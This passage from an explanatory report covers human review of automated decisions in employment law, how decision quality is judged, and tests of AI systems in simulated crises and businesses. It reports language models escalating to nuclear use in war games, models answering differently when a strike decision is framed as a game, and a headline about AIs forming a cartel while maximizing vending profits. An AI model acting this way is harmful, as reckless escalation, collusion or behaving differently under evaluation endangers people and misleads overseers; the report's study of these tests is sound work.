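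The same reasoning should apply when a software supplier scores warehouse workers and a manager dismisses whoever scores lowest. The court did not set a threshold for "strongly". As with officers who approve targets, a manager's high rate of agreement with the scores proves little unless a tribunal also knows what happened when the score was wrong.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, an entry in a collection of platform-work rulings, records Uber's statement that it deactivated a driver only after two employees on its risk team had agreed. The Amsterdam district court accepted this as human involvement.

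The appeal court disagreed in April 2023, in one of three linked rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola. It found that the review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). The drivers lost significant income when they lost their accounts, and Uber had not contacted them personally, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had also given the judges little evidence of what its review team in Krakow was qualified to assess. Having two reviewers sign was therefore no better than having one, because nothing showed that either could have found a mistake.

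The drivers had sued for information, so they won an explanation and not their jobs. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars have long disputed whether this covers any decision outside Article 22. It therefore mattered a great deal whether the review was real. In the Ola case, according to WageIndicator, drivers sought the logic behind a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of rides. According to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*, Uber then explained one dismissal sufficiently but not two others. In October 2023 a court held it liable for a penalty of nearly €600,000, which had grown by €4,000 a day.

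In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation linked to the drivers' campaign claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets each driver's pay and allocates rides with no human involved. If the court agrees, Uber couldn't fix the problem by having a person approve each fare. In a city with 100,000 rides a day, spending one minute on each fare would take 1,667 hours, or the working day of more than 200 people. Uber would have to rely on one of the article's exceptions or change how it sets fares.

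### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted a directive in 2024 for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It presumes that they are employees if the platform directs and controls them. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that automated monitoring and decision-making count as evidence of this, so a platform that manages people closely by software makes them look more like employees. The rules on automated decisions also protect the self-employed. They require platforms to do the following:

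- Have enough staff to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override it. A platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.
- Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives.
- Have a human take every decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- Give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect.
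- Answer a request for review in writing within two weeks, and put the decision right or pay compensation if it broke the worker's rights.

Under these rules a platform can't let its software suspend a courier because his rating has dropped. The protection for overseers is unusual and sensible, because an employee who expects to lose her job for reinstating too many couriers doesn't really have the authority to reverse the software's decisions.

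Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

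The delay matters because workers can bring a GDPR claim in every member state, but they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law. Until then, a national court can only interpret existing law in the directive's favour as far as that law's wording allows. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers, according to Human Rights Watch. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute considers the missed deadline unsurprising in countries with recent or coming elections. She is more worried about the Czech Republic, where she thinks the government could use the new law to weaken other workers' rights.

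### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes most software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as "high-risk". The duties for such software were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

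These duties concern design and staffing. Article 14 does not require a human to approve each dismissal, and a developer could comply fully while its customer gives the overseer a minute per case. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard. In Skitka's experiments, people trained about it were just as likely to miss what the machine failed to flag. The Act requires separate confirmation by two competent people only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features.

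### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a narrower law on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer there may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

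National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. If the reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't dismiss her based on that report. When an employer does dismiss an employee based on such a report, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the software and that a human corroborated the result. She can then ask for a description of the data about her. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law.

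The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer that calls the software one factor among many may decide that it owes no review or notice. To challenge that decision, the employee would have to learn about the software some other way.

### What makes a human review real

The four sets of rules ask for partly different things:

| Rules | Competence | Authority to reverse | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
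| GDPR Article 22, with the EU guidelines | Required | Required | All relevant data | No minimum |
| Platform Work Directive | Required, with training | Required, and overseers have protection | Written reasons for the worker, who can ask for a review | Enough staff, and two weeks to answer the worker |
| AI Act | Required, with training | Required | The system's limits and how to read its output | No minimum |
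| California | Not specified | Employer can't use output that the reviewer rejects | The software's data *or* other evidence | No minimum |

The warehouse worker discussed earlier had a faulty scanner that left gaps in its readings. The manager who signs the dismissal letter is competent and could refuse, but she has about a minute to decide. Under the GDPR, a court could call her signature symbolic. In California, she might comply by opening the scanner's log, but the log has the same gaps and would seem to support the dismissal. The reviewers of the school in Minab made the same kind of check when they relied on the record that was already wrong.

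A review can catch this error only if it uses information the software didn't use, and the simplest source is the worker. She could have explained in two minutes that her scanner kept losing its connection. The lack of personal contact in the Uber case was therefore a serious defect in the review. Legislators could require employers to hear the worker before a dismissal takes effect, which would also prevent one-minute reviews without setting a minimum length by law.

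### The employers' objections

Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he agreed unregulated software can harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even harmless tools. The 2026 law met much of this objection by dropping hiring, promotion and most advance notices. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reported that the California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the earlier bill because it treated contractors like employees and would make them more expensive for small firms. The new law leaves contractors out, which is hard to defend on the merits because a driver who depends on one app loses as much as an employee does when software cuts him off.

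The cost of review is a fair concern but easy to exaggerate. Suppose software at a large employer drafts 600 dismissals a month, 5% of them wrong. If a proper review takes 45 minutes of a manager's time at $40 an hour, reviewing all 600 costs $18,000. If the reviews catch 60% of the 30 errors, the employer pays $1,000 for each wrongful dismissal it prevents, which is probably less than the cost of replacing a worker. A one-minute review of every letter would cost only $400 in total but would prevent almost no wrongful dismissals.

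Employers can also cite the hiring studies, in which managers who overruled a test chose worse workers. But those managers were predicting how long applicants would stay, whereas a dismissal usually rests on a claim about the past, such as fraud or absence. The worker often has evidence about that claim that the software lacks. She also has an interest in being heard, even if hearing her doesn't improve the average decision.

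Uber argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The appeal court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the information drivers needed to understand a decision, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) from Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person affected may see. A driver accused of faking trips needs to know which trips are in question, but he can contest the accusation without knowing the threshold that triggered the alarm.

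Lawyers who advise employers also complain of uncertainty. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* warned in August that the definition of a platform covers much more than delivery and ride-hailing, and that much of the detail depends on each country. They are right, but governments caused much of the uncertainty by leaving the criteria for employment to national law and then missing the deadline.

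The rule that a human must decide every suspension is hardest to apply in emergencies. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that her driver is drunk, the platform should stop him within minutes. Its software could do that in a second, but the directive requires a human decision, so the platform needs someone on duty at night. That person can suspend the driver on thin evidence, provided that a colleague hears his side before any dismissal and the platform pays him for the lost shifts if the report was false.

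## How to judge whether a decision was good

Decision quality is how good a decision was given what could be known when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. If the platform suspends a driver for reportedly being drunk and a breath test clears him an hour later, the suspension may still have been the right decision, because the employee on duty couldn't have known the result. But an employee who ignored a test result on her screen can't use not knowing it as an excuse, because she could have known.

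### Outcome bias

People tend to rate a decision by its result even when the result reveals nothing relevant about the decision, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a heart operation would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

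The students might have suspected that the physician had missed a warning sign in the patient who died. Baron and Hershey avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

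Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. But most participants thought outcomes *should* count, and only 44 disagreed. Judging decisions by their results may therefore be a considered view for many people rather than a mistake.

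It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision partly by its outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is evidence about the decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because the decision-maker is then more likely to have neglected a warning. Outcomes also help people estimate the risk of similar decisions in future. Investigators who have complete logs of what an officer saw have less reason to consider the outcome than those who have to guess.

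### The reasonable commander

In late 1944, while retreating through northern Norway, the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate the county of Finnmark and force out its people to slow a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over Finnmark in 1948, though it convicted him of other crimes. According to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), the judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" rather than in hindsight.

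The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) describes the situation Rendulic faced. He knew that strong Soviet troops were pursuing him and that they had land routes available and ships that could land troops behind his lines. He had just lost his four best mountain divisions, about half his army's strength. Extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he couldn't easily have learned more.

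The judges looked at whether Rendulic had acted "within the limits of honest judgment", in a passage that Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark* reproduces. Honesty alone is a low standard, because a lazy or foolish commander can be honest. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, treats the ruling as the source of a stricter "reasonable commander" standard. In the case of Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslav tribunal similarly judged civilian casualties by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

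Judges at the same tribunal later disagreed about how much a court can infer from results. Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled several Serb-held towns in 1995. The trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful attacks, and convicted him in 2011. The appeal judges found that the evidence didn't support the 200-metre figure, and acquitted him in 2012 by three votes to two. A court can infer something about where a gunner aimed from where the shell landed, but only if it knows how much such shells normally scatter.

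Piątkowski applies the reasonable-commander standard to air attacks based on intelligence that later proves outdated or false. Commanders who bombed the school in Minab could rely on this standard if they had no reason to doubt the target record. The standard judges their decision by the facts as they appeared at the time, which would include any warnings they had read that the data were old.

### The business judgment rule

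Company law is more lenient. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by proving, for example, that the directors had a personal interest in the deal or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise, a court will replace their judgment with its own only if the decision had no rational business purpose.

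The best-known breach involved a seemingly good outcome. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, an American company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it for $55 a share, nearly half above the market price. They had met for two hours, heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and seen no written study of what the company was worth. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, and the case settled for $23.5 million. Disney's directors were not held liable for the payment of about $130 million to a president who left after 14 months. The courts thought the board's procedure fell well short of best practice but was not grossly negligent.

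One reason for this leniency is that investors want directors to take risks, and they can protect themselves by holding shares in many companies. A family in a war zone can't spread its risk like this. The case for giving commanders the benefit of the doubt is therefore weaker, though they usually have less time and worse information than directors.

### Judging a machine, or someone who relied on one

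Neither standard fully fits a machine. A drone has no honest belief or good faith to examine, and a court can't assess its reasons if the drone can't give them. But a court could still consider whether a reasonable commander with the same data would have attacked.

If the army kept the inputs and the exact version of the software, investigators can also rerun its decision with one fact changed, which they can't do with a general's decision. Suppose a drone correctly classified a lorry as a rocket launcher and attacked it. If the software still selects the lorry as a target when investigators edit out the launch tubes, but not when they edit out the lorry's shadow, the drone hit a real launcher for a bad reason. Such a test can be better evidence than an officer's memory of her reasons.

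A person who relied on a machine is easier to judge, because the reliance was her own decision. An inquiry can find out whether she knew how often the system errs in those conditions, whether she had contrary evidence, and whether she had time to check. An officer who accepts a score without asking how anyone tested the system resembles the Trans Union directors, who accepted a price without asking where it came from. But relying on a system can be reasonable only if someone has properly measured its error rate.

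### How many decisions a comparison needs

Suppose one targeting system harms civilians in 1% of its decisions and another in 2%. If each made 100 decisions, the first would cause one harmful error on average and the second would cause two. By luck alone, the second would look at least as safe as the first about 39% of the time.

Statisticians can calculate how many decisions a fair comparison needs. They usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If the harm rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, the number needed for each system is approximately

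*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For rates of 1% and 2%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 decisions on each side. Rates of 10% and 20% would need only about 200. Rare harms, which are often the worst, therefore take the longest to measure.

A clean record is limited evidence that a system is safe. A system that harms someone in 1% of its decisions has about a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without harming anybody. The decisions must also be comparable, so 2,000 strikes in a desert don't count towards the total for a city, and a major software update may require a new count. Some harms are never discovered, especially where the army doesn't investigate. Staged tests with known answers are often the only way to collect enough cases, although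 they don't measure performance in combat.

### Why accuracy misleads

A single figure for accuracy can be misleading even when testers have measured it perfectly. Suppose a district has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants. A classifier finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combatants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
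| Everyone else | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The classifier is right about 900 combatants and 94,050 non-combatants, so its accuracy is about 95%. But only 900 of the 5,850 people it flags, or about 15%, are combatants. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, even though it would identify no combatants.

The problem comes from the base rate, the share of combatants in the population. Even a small error rate among the 99% who aren't combatants produces many false alarms, as with the friendly aircraft that far outnumbered the Patriots' real targets. If 10% of the district were combatants, 67% of the people flagged by the same classifier would be combatants. For that share to reach 90% in the original district, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one noncombatant in 1,000 while still finding 900 combatants. The 90% that officers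 reported for Lavender was also the share of flagged names that were correct, not overall accuracy. A commander should therefore ask what share of the flagged people were combatants in a population like the one she faces.

People often overlook base rates when they judge decisions. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Even a positive result would raise the probability only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%, so the test couldn't justify treatment. Participants nevertheless rated the physician who ordered it between 11 and 17 on average, and the physician who rightly didn't between −9 and −1. Evaluators who reward visible thoroughness may encourage checks that can't change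 the decision.

### Calibration

Many systems give a probability with each classification. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. If a targeting system labels 200 vehicles as launchers with 90% confidence, about 180 of them should be launchers. If only 120 are, the system is overconfident.

Calibration makes it possible to judge a single decision without relying on its outcome. Suppose an army considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a correct strike is good. An attack is then worthwhile only if the probability of a correct identification is above 90%. An officer who attacks at a calibrated 97% has made a defensible decision even if she hits a bus, while attacking at 60% would be a bad decision even if the strike happened to destroy a launcher.

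A calibrated system can still be worthless. In the district with 1,000 combatants, a program that gave every resident a 1% chance of being a combatant would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish combatants from other residents. Calibration can fail when conditions change, for instance if the enemy starts disguising its launchers as buses.

### When experts disagree

All these measures assume that somebody can eventually establish the right answer. In triage, the process of deciding which casualties to treat first, experts often disagree on what that answer is. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, an emergency physician and a physician assistant agreed on only 28 of 50 written cases. The researchers selected 26 cases because earlier answers differed, and six other physicians were unanimous on 9 of them.

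The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called In the Moment for decisions of this kind. DARPA (2022) explained that the usual ways of evaluating AI require people to agree first on the right outcomes. The programme instead measures how closely an AI system's choices match those of a particular trusted person. Its manager, Turek (2024), defines trust as that person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system.

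Researchers give a medic short scenarios that force a choice, such as whether to treat several moderately injured soldiers or one in critical condition. They use the answers to estimate how much weight the medic gives to an attribute such as saving the most lives, then adjust an AI system to match. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a version in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the medic's profile. Finally, the medic rates decisions by anonymous decision-makers without knowing that they are AI systems.

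In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, nurses, physicians and paramedics. They thought that about 12 questions per attribute had been too few for a reliable profile. In a later study with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust and delegation when the attribute was saving the most lives, but when it was the survivors' quality of life, alignment predicted them only after the researchers changed how they scored the answers. Because they made this change after seeing the first results, the quality-of-life finding needs confirmation with new participants.

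The programme's evaluation team tested other attributes on 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that alignment predicted trust only weakly, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.23, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Participants chose an aligned system over an unadjusted one 85% of the time, which is the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. But a choice between two systems doesn't show that a medic would rather use either of them than decide for herself.

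British scientists ran trials with the same methods in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, described the trials but gave no results.

In the Moment measures agreement, which isn't the same as quality. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. An unadjusted AI system treats the thief first. A system set to value "moral desert" treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". A medic who shares that value may trust the second system more. But under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify priority in treating wounded soldiers, so a military medic who put merit ahead of medical need would break the law. Experts who disagree about the best decision can therefore still rule out some decisions as wrong.

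Willingness to delegate can also change for reasons that have little to do with a system's merits. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants who saw a system's output with a graph were willing to delegate more, but the graph didn't reliably make their delegation match their trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should weigh a system's values together with its accuracy and the actions available to it. For example, an AI medic with perfect priorities is still dangerous if it misjudges which patients are bleeding to death.

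A better evaluation would separate the factual predictions in a triage decision from the value judgments. Evaluators can check the calibration of predictions, such as whether a patient will survive an hour without treatment, over many cases. A panel could assess the value judgments by considering whether a competent medic could defend the decision and whether the system treats similar patients alike.

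### Accountability for process and for outcomes

An organisation can hold people to account for how they decided or for what happened. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People were most likely to weigh the evidence even-handedly if they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience had a legitimate reason to ask, cared about accuracy, and cared more about the process than about a particular result.

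If people expect to answer for outcomes, they may defend a mistake instead of correcting it. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), participants chose a product to invest in, learned that it was doing badly and then divided more money between products. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less of this money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on results. A commander whose promotion depends on an operation's success may likewise send more troops to rescue it.

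Outcome accountability could also direct effort to the wrong places. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They attribute this to people making the choices they expect to feel good about once they know the outcome. Accountability for results would probably strengthen this tendency. Suppose two rescues are equally important, the first with an 80% chance of success and the second with a 10% chance, and an extra day of planning would add five percentage points to either. The day is equally valuable for both, but an officer who expects to be judged by results may spend it on the first because the second will probably fail anyway.

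Process accountability has a different weakness, because people can follow a bad procedure perfectly. Analysts reviewed the school in Minab several times, and an evaluator who counted the reviews would have rated them well. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The second group was better at sharing what they knew.

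The tournament's results probably differ from those of the earlier experiments because forecasters made many predictions and learned how each one turned out, so luck mattered less. Outcomes are therefore a fair basis for judging a targeting system with thousands of comparable decisions, or a manager with hundreds of reviewed dismissals. A captain who launches one munition should be judged on how she made the decision, but her army should use the outcomes of many such launches to check whether the procedure it gave her works. Some decisions, such as how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, are too rare to judge by outcomes, so evaluators have to rely on the process and on simulated crises.

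## Tests of AI systems in simulated crises and in running businesses

Simulated crises also provide the main evidence on how AI systems behave when they hold command themselves. Researchers have had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play national leaders, draw up attack plans and run shops. How much each test proves depends on how the researchers defined a good decision, whether people tried the same task, and whether the result would hold when the stakes are real.

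### Early war games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models such as GPT-4 control eight fictional nations in simulated conflicts, and scored every action by how escalatory it was. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The scores did not reflect whether an action was justified, and the study had no human players for comparison. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design to study legal risk and moral harm.

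Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the framing of the scenario, and couldn't represent real differences between opponents. The study is a good reason not to use those models as substitutes for experts, but it doesn't establish which group decided better, because the experts weren't facing a real war either and the less aggressive choice isn't always the better one.

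### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested how models behave over a long crisis, in which they can build a reputation and exploit it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

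In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had a deadline set by the scenario.

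| Model | Used nuclear weapons | At least threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.)

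At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In his main text, Payne writes that only Gemini chose it deliberately, and that accidents turned two less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. In some footnotes, however, he writes that GPT-5.2 chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing.

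These percentages are imprecise because each model played a side only 14 times. Even if Claude Sonnet 4 would start an all-out nuclear war in 10% of such crises, there would be a 23% chance (0.9^14) that it started none in these tests.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that its training to avoid harmful answers set a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He can't prove this from outside OpenAI, and he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. Even so, an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

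### Did the rules reward escalation?

In Payne's game, a good decision helps to win territory. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A nuclear exchange damages both sides' forces, but deaths don't affect the final balance. A model that refused to make concessions may have been playing sensibly under these rules, which would make its behaviour less alarming than it looks.

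The briefings may also have encouraged drama. They described one leader as unpredictable and "prone to dramatic gestures", and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Payne accepts that it is fair to ask whether he primed the models to act out the Cold War. He replies that a recognisable setting lets the models use what they know about strategy. He adds that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the same briefings led to very different behaviour.

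This answer explains the differences between models well, but it is weaker on their similarities. All three played under the same rules and briefings, which could explain why nearly every game turned nuclear. Payne could test this by rerunning the games with a penalty for casualties or a reward for a settlement. He also had no human players and instead compares the results with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. But people playing for territory under his rules might have escalated too.

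The framing of a test can determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in a scenario where only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them always wins. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A war game may therefore measure how a model plays games rather than what it would advise a general. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) makes a related claim about tests of a model's values.

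Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that newer models may behave differently. His results matter more for decision support, since a model that treats a small nuclear strike as an ordinary next step could give bad advice even without the authority to act. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers non-proliferation and arms control, where the best result may be an agreement rather than a victory.

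### Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on everyday military staff work. In a series of experiments called DASH, officers and AI tools drew up courses of action, which are options for carrying out a mission such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

In DASH-2, held in August 2025, AI tools produced plans about 400 times faster than the staff, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans (320 seconds each), while the tools took about eight seconds to produce ten (0.8 seconds each). But some of the tools' plans wouldn't have worked, and the general who announced the results said that humans would have to check them "for the foreseeable future".

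Having to check the plans removes much of the software's advantage. If an officer takes five minutes to check each plan, checking ten plans from the software takes 50 minutes, while writing and checking three plans by hand takes 31 minutes. The software would save time only if the officer stopped at the first good plan or if its plans were reliable enough to need less checking.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with more encouraging results. Six companies' tools competed with American, Canadian and British personnel on tasks such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (January 2026), the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% of the human plans. People took about 19 minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine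 teaming in battle management* says the software took under a minute but also calls it "up to 90% faster", although going from 19 minutes to one would be about 95% faster.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and Breaking Defense's account doesn't identify the graders or their criteria. No one carried the plans out, so a plan counted as good if it looked sound to the graders. If they knew which plans came from software, that could have biased them for or against those plans.

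The test conditions were also hard for the human participants. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, parts of which the people forgot but the software retained. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

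The 97% is the score of the best of six tools, while the 48% covers the human plans in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores overstates how good it is. Suppose six equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each tool's long-run rate of workable plans was 85%. The best of the six would still score about 93% on average, by luck. This effect can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the average score of the six tools would have been a fairer comparison.

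DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that software can help a staff with an unfamiliar problem when the data is well prepared, but much weaker evidence that the software could command. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

### A simulated vending machine business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, measures management skill with a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. It also has to deal with late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the model's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

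On 23 September 2026, the five leaders in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* were:

| Model | Final balance |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

The two Claude models are only $245 apart, so their order means little. Progress has been fast. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

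Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. It calculated this figure by assuming earnings of about $206 a day for 302 days. A real person might do much worse over a simulated year, so the estimate shows how much the models could improve rather than how they compare with human managers.

### When a higher score means worse management

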